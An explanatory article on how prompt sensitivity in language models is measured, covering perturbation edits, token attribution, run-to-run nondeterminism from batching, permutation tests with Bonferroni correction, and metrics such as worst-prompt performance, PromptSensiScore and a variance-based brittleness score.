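# Measuring prompt sensitivity in language models and finding which prompt tokens matter

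## What is prompt sensitivity, and how does a perturbation test work?

A large language model takes text, the prompt, and generates more text, the completion. Two prompts that make the same request can get different completions because one contains a typo, an extra space or different phrasing. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines prompt sensitivity as how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of its prompt. Most measurements use a narrower definition, which is how much the output changes under meaning-preserving edits. These edits leave the request, and therefore the correct answer, unchanged.

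Researchers study prompt sensitivity by perturbation, which means deliberately editing a prompt and recording what happens to the completion. To measure how stable completions are, a tester edits a large set of prompts in ways that shouldn't change the answer and counts how often it changes. A tester can also find which parts of a prompt the completion depends on by editing one word at a time and giving each word an attribution score, a number for the change that followed. A completion can be stable and still depend on a single word. For example, a model can answer "Paris" to every rewording of "What is the capital of France?" and still depend entirely on the word "France", as it should.

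Scoring the parts of an input comes from computer vision, where a heat map called a saliency map marks the regions of an image that most influenced a model's output. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input, many of them invented more or less independently. The research company Leap later built PIZZA, an open-source tool that draws saliency maps over prompts. Stability testing instead grew out of software that deliberately damages data. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, cites GeCo, a 2013 program that corrupted personal records to test systems for matching them across databases. By 2024, researchers were running stability tests on large language models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews that work, including a study in which Mizrahi and colleagues ran more than 6.5 million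 test instances on 20 models and found that paraphrasing prompts could change which model performed best. It also reports that Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

### From prompt to completion

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In one of Leap's examples, "pencils" becomes three tokens, "pen", "cil" and "s". Tokenizers differ between models, and companies replace them. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 can produce up to about 35% more tokens from the same text than the previous one.

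Tokenization is one reason an edit that a person barely notices can greatly change the model's input. A misspelled common word breaks into fragments that seldom occur in training text. The tokens can also change while the text stays the same, since most words can be split in more than one way. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) tests this separately from typos, which also change the visible text.

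Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole completion is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ of $L$ tokens, let $q_t$ be the probability of the completion's token number $t$, given the prompt and the completion tokens before it. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = q_1 \, q_2 \cdots q_L, \qquad \log p(y \mid x) = \log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_L.$$ The logarithm, or log-probability, is the more practical quantity. A hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each have a joint probability of about $10^{-30}$, while the log-probability is a manageable −69. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and closer to zero means more likely.

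A decoding method chooses a token at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. At temperature zero, sampling amounts to greedy decoding. A greedy completion is in principle the same every time, but this is not guaranteed for hosted models. Anthropic notes that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. With either method, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a small shift in probability near the start can change the rest of the completion.

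### The choices in a test

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that three choices fully specify any explanation method that removes parts of an input: how to remove them, which model behavior to measure, and how to summarize the effects. Tests on prompts involve slightly broader versions of these choices: how to edit the prompt, which output quantity to measure, and what comparison to make. They also involve a practical choice, the level of access to the model, which limits the other three.

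**The edit.** Eight kinds cover nearly everything in use. The examples all start from the question "Which is a renewable resource?"

| Kind of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Which is a resource? |
| Masking | Which is a \_\_\_ resource? |
| Substitution | Which is a sustainable resource? |
| Typo | Which is a renewabel resource? |
| Spacing and padding | The same question with five blank lines before and after it |
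| Added context | You are a patient teacher. Which is a renewable resource? |
| Paraphrase | Which of these resources does nature replace? |
| Changed template | "Question: … Answer:" becomes "Q: … A:" |

Researchers usually score tokens by deleting or masking them, because both methods remove information from the prompt. Masking leaves a placeholder, so the sentence keeps its structure. Researchers use the other kinds of perturbation mostly to test stability.

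Edits with the same name can differ in strength. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) changes one character per word in 5% to 30% of the words. The default typo setting in *Brittlebench*, a testing system from Meta (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, then applies a second 50% probability to the characters. Both edits are called "typos", but they differ too much for their results to be directly comparable. Tran addresses this with a shared catalog of 68 edits, each with a fixed name and settings. The rule-based edits produce identical text when given the same input, settings and random seed.

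Where the edits are made also matters. The typo experiments in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* edit only the natural-language part of a problem and leave answer-format markers alone. On one set of programming tasks, they edit only the written description inside the code, because a syntax error introduced by the tester could be mistaken for a failure of the model.

The simplest output to record is the completion's text, or whether the answer is right. Exact text is a poor guide for longer completions. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which are different strings with different probabilities but give the same advice. The paper compares meanings using embeddings, which are lists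 of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A tester can also fix one completion and record its log-probability under each version of the prompt. The log-probability often changes well before the text does.

A tester can compare one edited prompt with its original, or a whole set of prompts with their edited versions. With a set, comparing only averages can hide changes in individual answers. Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", throughout a science test. Average accuracy hardly moved on any model, yet around fifty answers changed on each, because the edit made some correct answers wrong and corrected others. To score tokens, the tester also needs a rule for dividing the change among them.

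Black-box methods need only prompts and outputs, so they run on any model. Some of them also use log-probabilities, which not every provider returns. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them on request. A tester who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can get every log-probability and can also calculate directly how the output responds to small changes in the input.

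Companies differ in whether they let testers see log-probabilities and set the temperature. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that Google returns log-probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens at each step and that Anthropic has never returned any. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both temperature and log-probability settings unless they turn off the reasoning the model does before answering. Developers can turn it off in the smaller GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model in the guide. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. An outside tester of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 therefore gets only text and cannot request greedy decoding. Testers may also have to guess how a model splits text into tokens. Leap had no access to the tokenizers of closed models, so PIZZA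 substitutes the tokenizer of GPT-2, a much older model.

### When a change is the right response

Prompt sensitivity is a fault only when an edit that should not matter changes the model's output, since a model that ignored its prompt would be perfectly stable but useless. Whoever designs a perturbation test therefore has to decide in advance which edits should not change the output.

Rauba and colleagues built this into a test of medical advice. They asked models for recommendations on cardiovascular disease for invented patients and used the British NICE treatment guidelines as the standard. Some edits changed a detail that should not affect the advice, such as the patient's name. Others changed the cholesterol level or diabetes status enough to put the patient in a different risk group, for which the guidelines call for different advice. A test with only the first kind of edit could detect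 a model that reacts to the name, but not one that overlooks the cholesterol level.

It can be hard to decide whether an edit preserves a question's meaning. Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps everything needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions after the four riskiest kinds of edit (typos, dropped function words, merged words and split words), and it found five failures. Three human annotators labeled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's verdicts matched theirs 94% of the time. The failures came from edits to small but critical words. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can damage a question's logic, and deleting "of" can make a quantity ambiguous.

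Tran instead asked a different model whether the two texts *mean* the same, and the results were less uniform. Formatting and padding edits passed every time, but word-level edits passed only 74% of the time. Those rates come from just six source texts, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the criteria do differ, most clearly for personas, which are instructions such as "Act as a doctor". Romanou and colleagues count personas as harmless because the answer to an exam question does not depend on who is answering. Tran's judge model often classified this sort of added framing as a change in meaning. Rauba and colleagues expected medical advice to stay the same under "Act as a doctor" and to change under "Act as a comedian". The exam criterion is the clearest of these, but it works only for questions with one correct answer.

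### One prompt, worked by hand

Take the prompt "Which is a renewable resource, trees or aluminum? Answer in one word." Suppose the tester can see log-probabilities, each answer is a single token, and the remaining probability is spread over other tokens. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Version of the prompt | P("trees") | P("aluminum") | log P("trees") | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
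| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.36 | trees |
| Doubled space after "Which" | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.51 | trees |
| "Which isss aaaa renewable resource" | 0.35 | 0.45 | −1.05 | aluminum |
| "a" deleted | 0.69 | 0.21 | −0.37 | trees |
| "renewable" deleted | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.69 | trees |

The rows for the doubled space and the stretched letters are relevant to stability because neither edit changes the request. A tester who sees only greedy text would report that one of the two edits changed the answer. The log-probabilities show that the other edit, the doubled space, also had an effect, lowering the log-probability of "trees" by 0.15 without changing the answer.

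The two deletions instead test which words the answer depends on. This method, called leave-one-out, scores each word by removing it alone. Removing "a" causes a drop of about 0.01 and removing "renewable" causes a drop of 0.34, so "renewable" gets a much higher attribution score. The drop for "renewable" is more than twice the drop for the doubled space, but only the drop for the doubled space is a flaw in the model. Without "renewable", the question has two correct answers, so the model should be less sure of "trees".

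Tran recorded a real case of the stretched-letter flip, in which a model changed its answer from "trees" to "aluminum" on a multiple-choice version of the question from the science test ARC-Challenge. The answer choices were untouched. In another case, doubled spaces changed a model's choice of an opaque object from a brick wall to stained glass windows. Tran picked these cases as illustrations, and they are not typical. Across the test's 1,172 questions, stretched letters lowered accuracy by 1.88 percentage points on average and doubled spaces by 0.34.

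The arithmetic above assumes that the tester can see the model's probabilities and that the model uses greedy decoding. If the model sampled instead, even the unedited prompt would produce "aluminum" one time in five. A tester who saw only the output text and ran each version once could easily mistake chance for an effect of the edit.

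## How can a real change be told apart from chance?

Suppose a tester samples one answer to the renewable-resource prompt, doubles a space in the prompt, and samples another. With the invented probabilities above, the two answers differ about 52% of the time. But two runs of the unedited prompt differ about 47% of the time, so a single before-and-after comparison gives almost no evidence about whether the extra space had an effect.

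Real models also vary when the prompt stays the same. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with an unchanged prompt and 57% with a slightly changed one. For Llama-3.1-8B at the same temperature, the figures were 9% and 27%. A tester who hadn't repeated the unchanged prompt would have attributed all of the variation to the edits.

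### Why temperature zero is not enough

Many current models don't offer greedy decoding, which seems the obvious way to prevent chance variation. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment*, tested seven commercial models, each through two online services. The 70 prompts asked whether a medical device's documents met a requirement, and each model had to answer with a label, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every prompt five times a day on two days. The label changed for at least one prompt in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service.

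Eight of the routes rejected temperature zero. Four more, all Google's, accepted the setting but ignored it, according to Google's documentation. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model also accepts the setting without effect. A model can therefore accept temperature zero without an error and still not decode greedily. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which five same-day runs disagreed.

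| Model and service | Label | Passages cited | Any of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Seeing no change in five runs is weak evidence that the output is stable. At the 5% significance level, it rules out only a per-run chance of change above about 45%, because a 45% chance would still leave all five runs unchanged about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$).

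Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that ran at temperature zero and without reasoning, so random sampling can't explain its four label changes. The likely cause is rounding. A language model adds up very many numbers for every token, and computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1.

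There is some dispute about why the order of additions changes between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the changes to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order of additions, so a completion can depend on how busy the server is. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, gives the same explanation for SGLang, its software for running models. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) works on many pieces of a sum at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong, since its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

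Suzuki tested this by sending the 70 prompts to an open model, Gemma 4 31B, from eight senders at once. When the software kept the order of additions fixed regardless of batch size, all 350 outputs matched those from a run that sent one request at a time. With that feature turned off and everything else unchanged, the text varied on 58 prompts and the label on five. This is good evidence for the batching explanation, at least on that server. The fixed order made the run 18% slower, which may be one reason commercial services don't guarantee it.

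The variation is larger when the model is closer to a tie between tokens. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying numbers of other requests and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably. This is because the model computes probabilities from raw scores, and when rounding shifts a token's score by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ changes by roughly $p(1-p)\,\delta$, which is $0.25\,\delta$ at $p = 0.5$ but only about $0.01\,\delta$ at $p = 0.99$.

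One near-tie between candidate tokens is enough to make two completions of the same prompt diverge. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware setup, while on another "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

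Most such differences are harmless, but they can affect test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, compared with under 2 points for two models that don't reason at length. Long reasoning gives a model more chances to hit a near-tie, where a different choice of token affects every token after it. The variation almost disappeared when they used 32-bit numbers, which need less rounding than the usual 16-bit ones.

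Greedy decoding would be a crude measure even if it were perfectly repeatable. It missed the effect of the doubled space in the hand-worked example, and it can also exaggerate effects. If an edit moves "trees" from 51% to 49% and "aluminum" from 49% to 51%, the greedy answer flips, though the probabilities have hardly changed. *GYROval* (2026) cites Miller's related warning that setting the temperature to zero can make an estimate less precise. In a true/false example, doing so tripled the variance, from 1/12 to 1/4.

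### Comparing two sets of completions

Rauba and colleagues accept that completions vary and ask whether the edit adds to the variation. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, has four steps.

1. Sample $k$ completions from the original prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_k$, and $k$ from the edited prompt, $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$.
2. Convert each completion into an embedding $e(y)$. Measure the similarity of two completions by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way:

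$$s(y_i, y_j) = \frac{e(y_i) \cdot e(y_j)}{\lVert e(y_i) \rVert \, \lVert e(y_j) \rVert}.$$

3. Collect the similarities within the original set, $P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}$, and those across the two sets, $P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j)\}$. The effect size $\omega$ is the distance between these two collections. The usual choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all (using base-2 logarithms).
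4. Pool all $2k$ completions, split them at random into two groups of $k$, and recompute $\omega$. Do this $B$ times and count the random splits whose $\omega$ is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + B}.$$

The last step is a permutation test, which randomly shuffles the labels "original" and "edited" among the completions. If the edit had no effect, the labels are arbitrary, and the real split should look like a random one. A small p-value means that few random splits separate the completions as well as the real one does. The test reuses existing completions, so it adds no model calls.

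The shuffle moves whole completions because the similarity scores aren't interchangeable. Each completion contributes to many scores, so those scores tend to rise and fall together. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) assumed the scores were interchangeable in an earlier version of the method, described in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*.

The test also assumes that only the edit differs between the two sets. In Suzuki's data, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but for one or two prompts the label changed between days. A tester who ran the original prompt on Monday and the edited one on Tuesday could therefore get a small p-value because of a change at Google, not the edit. Alternating runs of the two prompts avoids this.

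The within-set and across-set similarities must also compare the same kind of thing. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked both models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each, then asked five rewordings of each question, also 30 times each. GPT-5's answers scored as significantly *more* alike across rewordings than across repeats of one question. However, the repeat score compares single answers, while the rewording score compares averages of 30 answers. Averaging removes most of the run-to-run variation, so the two scores can't show how much the rewording mattered. The four steps above avoid this problem by comparing single completions in both collections.

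### A worked example, with one test and with forty

Suppose four runs of the original prompt all answer "trees" and four runs of an edited version all answer "aluminum". For simplicity, we score each pair of answers as 1 if they are identical and 0 if they differ, instead of using embeddings. Every similarity in $P_0$ is 1 and every similarity in $P_1$ is 0, so $\omega$ is 1, its maximum.

There are 70 ways to split eight answers into two labeled groups of four, few enough to check them all. Only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give an $\omega$ of 1, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, which is below the conventional 5% threshold.

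With four runs per prompt, the test can detect a complete reversal but not much less. If the original prompt gave "trees" in three of four runs and the edited prompt gave it in one, the p-value would be 1, because all 70 splits have an $\omega$ at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the tester edits each token of a 40-token prompt in turn and runs a test for each edit. At the 5% threshold, an edit with no effect has a 5% chance of looking significant. If none of the 40 edits has an effect, the tester should expect two false alarms on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%.

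The standard remedy, and the default that Rauba and colleagues suggest, is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each p-value must be at most $0.05/40 = 0.00125$. The smallest p-value that $B$ shuffles can produce is $1/(1+B)$, so the tester needs at least 799 shuffles. The code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), which applies the method token by token, defaults to 500 shuffles, for which the formula gives a minimum p-value of about 0.002, above the 0.00125 required here.

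More shuffles can't make up for too few completions. With six runs of each prompt, even the complete reversal from "trees" to "aluminum" has a p-value of 2/924, or 0.0022, which is above the corrected threshold. With seven runs, the p-value falls to 2/3,432, or 0.0006, which is below it. The tester therefore needs at least 287 completions, seven from the original prompt and seven from each of the 40 edited versions, and more to detect subtler changes.

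### What the test found

Rauba and colleagues first tried the method on personas. They asked nine models, none newer than 2024, a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected only the four non-medical personas to shift the answers. The table gives effect sizes for three of the models. The last column shows results from repeating the GPT-3.5 experiment with Jasper, a different embedding model. One star means a p-value below 0.05, two below 0.01 and three below 0.001.

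| Persona | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-3.5 with Jasper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.07\*\*\* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.03\*\*\* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.05\*\*\* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.09\*\*\* |
| Comedian | 0.32\*\*\* | 0.24 | 0.36\*\*\* | 0.36\*\*\* |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26\* | 0.31\*\* | 0.04\*\*\* |
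| NeurIPS reviewer | 0.28\*\* | 0.28\* | 0.30\*\* | 0.14\*\*\* |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33\*\* | 0.19 | 0.48\*\*\* |

Rauba and colleagues correctly report that no medical persona had a significant effect in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They also write that most of the other personas did. That is true of GPT-3.5, where three out of four did, but in GPT-4 only the comedian and the reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, shifted the answers significantly. The robot's effect was smaller than that of any medical persona.

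The paper reports no correction for multiple tests here, although it recommends one. With eight personas, the corrected threshold is 0.00625. The comedian is then the only GPT-4 result that certainly remains significant, since two stars could mean a p-value above or below that threshold.

The paper also concludes that the seven smaller models show no such pattern and are less robust. Across these models, medical personas had a significant effect in 7 of 28 tests and other personas in 6 of 28, which fits that conclusion. But one of the seven, Llama-3.1-8B, matches the expected pattern better than GPT-4 does.

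The 2024 version of the work also tested paraphrases of a question, which is closer to ordinary prompt sensitivity. The share of paraphrases that caused a significant shift ranged from 5% for GPT-3.5 to 45% for the weakest model, with GPT-4 at 15%. Chance alone would produce 5%, so GPT-3.5 showed no sign of sensitivity. This version treated similarity scores as interchangeable, so its p-values are less reliable than the later ones.

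The cardiovascular test from the previous section is better designed, because some of its edits *should* change the advice. For each model, Rauba and colleagues computed the share of edits that should change the advice and did produce a significant shift, and the share of irrelevant edits that produced one. A good model has a high first rate and a low second rate. Both rates rise as the p-value threshold becomes more lenient, so the best model depends on how many false reactions a user will accept. Phi-3 was best when false reactions were limited to 1%, and Mistral-7B was best at 5%. Rauba and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare models on the same task.

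### What a p-value leaves open

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the edit had no effect. The sample may have been too small, as with the three-to-one answers above. When Rauba and colleagues lengthened the healthcare prompt, no persona had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens, not even the child or the comedian. We can't tell from the p-values whether a short instruction matters less in a long prompt or the test had become too weak to pick up the difference.

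The test may also miss a change because the embedding model doesn't register it. Two treatment plans that differ only in a dose could have nearly identical embeddings, even though the difference matters a great deal to the patient. Rauba and colleagues state that a non-significant result means no detectable shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure, not that the two distributions are the same.

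Whether a change counts as significant can depend on the embedding model. With OpenAI's ada-002, the default, no medical persona shifted GPT-3.5's answers significantly. With Jasper and two other embedding models, all eight personas did. Changing the distance measure in step 3 can have a similar effect, and all eight personas were also significant under three versions of a measure called energy distance. The child and the comedian still had the largest effects under all three alternative embedding models, so the top of the ranking is less sensitive to the choice of embedding model than the significance of any one persona. A tester should choose the embedding model and the distance measure before looking at the results.

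Almost any edit changes the output probabilities a little, so a sensitive enough test with enough completions will call almost any edit significant. Finding the most differences is therefore a poor reason to choose a test setup. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) objects that standard tests can reject "no difference" for rewordings that no user would care about. It proposes widening the null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, to cover a set of irrelevant rewordings, so that an edit counts as significant only if its effect goes beyond theirs.

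*Compared to What?* (2026) reaches a similar design by pairing each edit of interest with a baseline edit to the same prompt. If $p_i$ is the model's output distribution for prompt $i$, $p'_i$ the distribution after the edit of interest and $p''_i$ the distribution after the baseline edit, the test uses the difference

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p'_i) - d(p_i, p''_i),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two distributions. The edit of interest passes only if $\Delta_i$ is reliably above zero on average across prompts. For the personas, a suitable baseline might be a harmless sentence of the same length. "Act as a comedian" would then have to shift the answers more than that sentence does.

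## How is prompt sensitivity turned into a number?

A prompt sensitivity test produces a grid of results, with a row for each test question, or item, and a column for each version of the prompt. To compare models, a tester has to reduce each model's grid to a single number. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Suppose we give two models the same four true-or-false statements, using four differently worded prompts. Model A answers "true" every time. Model B answers "true" to every statement under prompts 1 and 2, and "false" to every statement under prompts 3 and 4.

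| Item | Correct answer | Model A, all prompts | Model B, prompts 1 and 2 | Model B, prompts 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | true | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | false | wrong | wrong | right |
| 4 | false | wrong | wrong | right |

Both models score 50% under every prompt, but rewording the request never changes Model A's answers and can change all of Model B's.

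### Comparing accuracy across prompts

The simplest metric is the spread, which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define as the accuracy under the best prompt minus the accuracy under the worst. If $a_j$ is the accuracy under prompt $j$,

$$\text{spread} = \max_j a_j - \min_j a_j.$$

The calculation needs only graded answers, but finding the best and worst prompts can be expensive because each new prompt has to be run through the test. Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread to reduce this cost. It generates prompt formats from rules that vary the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering of answer choices. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's accuracy. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a few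 more questions, and updates that format's distribution, so promising formats get most of the testing. It uses half its budget to find the best format and half to find the worst. Trying 320 formats on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

The spread depends on how many prompts the tester tries. Sclar and colleagues call their results from 10 formats a lower bound, since more extreme formats may exist. Chance can also inflate the spread. If a model guesses at random on 1,000 true/false questions, the spread across 10 equally good prompts will still average about 5 percentage points. With 100 questions, it will average about 15 points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the standard deviation of the accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_n$, which depends less on the two most extreme prompts.

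Both metrics are zero for Model A and Model B, because Model B's gains and losses cancel out. Something similar happens with real models. Hua and colleagues ran Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge with 12 prompt templates, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point. Human annotators graded its answers to 50 of the questions, and on seven of them the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

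### Counting changes within items

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, take the lowest score for each item across all its wordings, then average over the items. If $y_{ij}$ is the score on item $i$ under prompt $j$, and there are $I$ items,

$$\text{worst-prompt performance} = \frac{1}{I} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \min_j y_{ij}.$$

The worst wording can differ from item to item, so flips in opposite directions don't cancel out. Model A scores 50% and Model B scores 0%. The method also works for open-ended requests if a judge model supplies the scores. Cao and colleagues scored each response by the estimated chance that GPT-4 Turbo would prefer it to GPT-4 Turbo's own response.

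Adding wordings can lower this metric but never raise it. For Llama-2-70B-chat, it averaged 29.2% with one wording, 14.0% with five and 9.4% with all 11, so two results are comparable only if they use the same number of wordings. Random sampling also lowers it. With the invented probabilities from the renewable-resource example, a model that samples its answers says "trees" 70% of the time. If a tester sent the unedited prompt 11 times, there would be a 98% chance ($1 - 0.7^{11}$) of getting at least one other answer, which would give the item a score of zero.

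PromptSensiScore compares every pair of prompts for the same item. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, define it, for $n$ prompts, as

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k} |y_{ij} - y_{ik}|}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad \text{PromptSensiScore} = \frac{1}{I} \sum_{i=1}^{I} S_i.$$

When answers are either right or wrong, this is the chance that switching between two randomly chosen wordings changes whether the answer is right. Model A scores 0. On each item, four of Model B's six prompt pairs give one right and one wrong answer, so it scores 0.67, the maximum for four prompts. The maximum for 12 prompts is 0.55, so this metric also depends on the number of prompts. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model robust if it scores below 0.1, but they note that some uses, such as coding assistants, may need more stability. Liu and Chu still used the metric in 2026.

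### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, measures how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the prompt's wording and how much comes from some items being harder than others.

Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly under prompt $j$, and 0 if not. Let $p_i$ be the share of prompts under which it gets item $i$ right, and $\bar{p}$ its overall accuracy. The difference between any one result and the overall accuracy has two parts:

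$$y_{ij} - \bar{p} = (p_i - \bar{p}) + (y_{ij} - p_i).$$

Now square both sides and average over the whole grid. The cross term, $2(p_i - \bar{p})(y_{ij} - p_i)$, averages to zero, because the differences $y_{ij} - p_i$ sum to zero for each item. Since every result is 0 or 1, the average of $(y_{ij} - p_i)^2$ for one item is $p_i(1 - p_i)$. The total variance is therefore

$$V = \underbrace{\frac{1}{I}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}_{V_{\text{item}}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{I}\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

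$V_{\text{item}}$ is large when the model gets some items right far more often than others, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is large when it gets the same item right under some prompts and wrong under others. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}/V$.

Models A and B both have an overall accuracy of 0.5 and a total variance of 0.25. For Model A, the values of $p_i$ are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0 and the brittleness score is 0. For Model B, every $p_i$ is 0.5, so $V_{\text{item}}$ is 0, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.25 and the brittleness score is 1.

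PromptSensiScore is closely related. For right-or-wrong answers it equals $\frac{2n}{n-1} V_{\text{prompt}}$, so it measures the same instability without dividing by the total variance. That division can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose two more models each answer 100 items under 12 prompts:

| | Always right | Always wrong | Right under half the prompts | PromptSensiScore | Brittleness score |
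|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 96 | 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Model D | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Model D is unstable on five times as many items as Model C, yet its brittleness score is less than half as high. Model C makes so few mistakes that its four unstable items account for about half of a very small total variance. An accurate model can therefore have a high brittleness score even if its answers don't change often.

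To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the variances before dividing:

$$\Pi_m = \frac{\sum_b V_{\text{prompt},b}}{\sum_b V_b}.$$

This gives less weight to benchmarks with little variance. If rows C and D were one model's results on two benchmarks, its brittleness score would be 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the average of the two separate scores. Summing across models instead of benchmarks gives a brittleness score for a benchmark.

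The split so far leaves out the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. With that included, the total has three parts:

$$V = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{run}}.$$

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they couldn't separate the last two parts. They assume that $V_{\text{run}}$ is small and call their figure for the prompt part an upper bound. The assumption matters most for models that don't decode greedily. For example, a model that guessed at random on every true/false item would have a brittleness score close to 1 over many prompts, even though the wording made no difference. Repeating each prompt would let a tester estimate $V_{\text{run}}$ and subtract it.

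### Comparing answers without grading them

Metrics based on graded answers can't detect a change from one wrong answer to another. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) point out in *POSIX* that a model giving the same wrong answer every time is less sensitive than one giving a new wrong answer for each prompt, even though both have the same accuracy.

The easiest way to detect these changes is to compute the variation ratio, the share of answers that differ from the most common one. If the most common answer appears $f$ times across $n$ prompts, the ratio is $1 - f/n$. It is 0 for every item with Model A and 0.5 with Model B. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) uses this ratio. It can be computed from text alone, without an answer key, but it suits only tasks with short, fixed answers.

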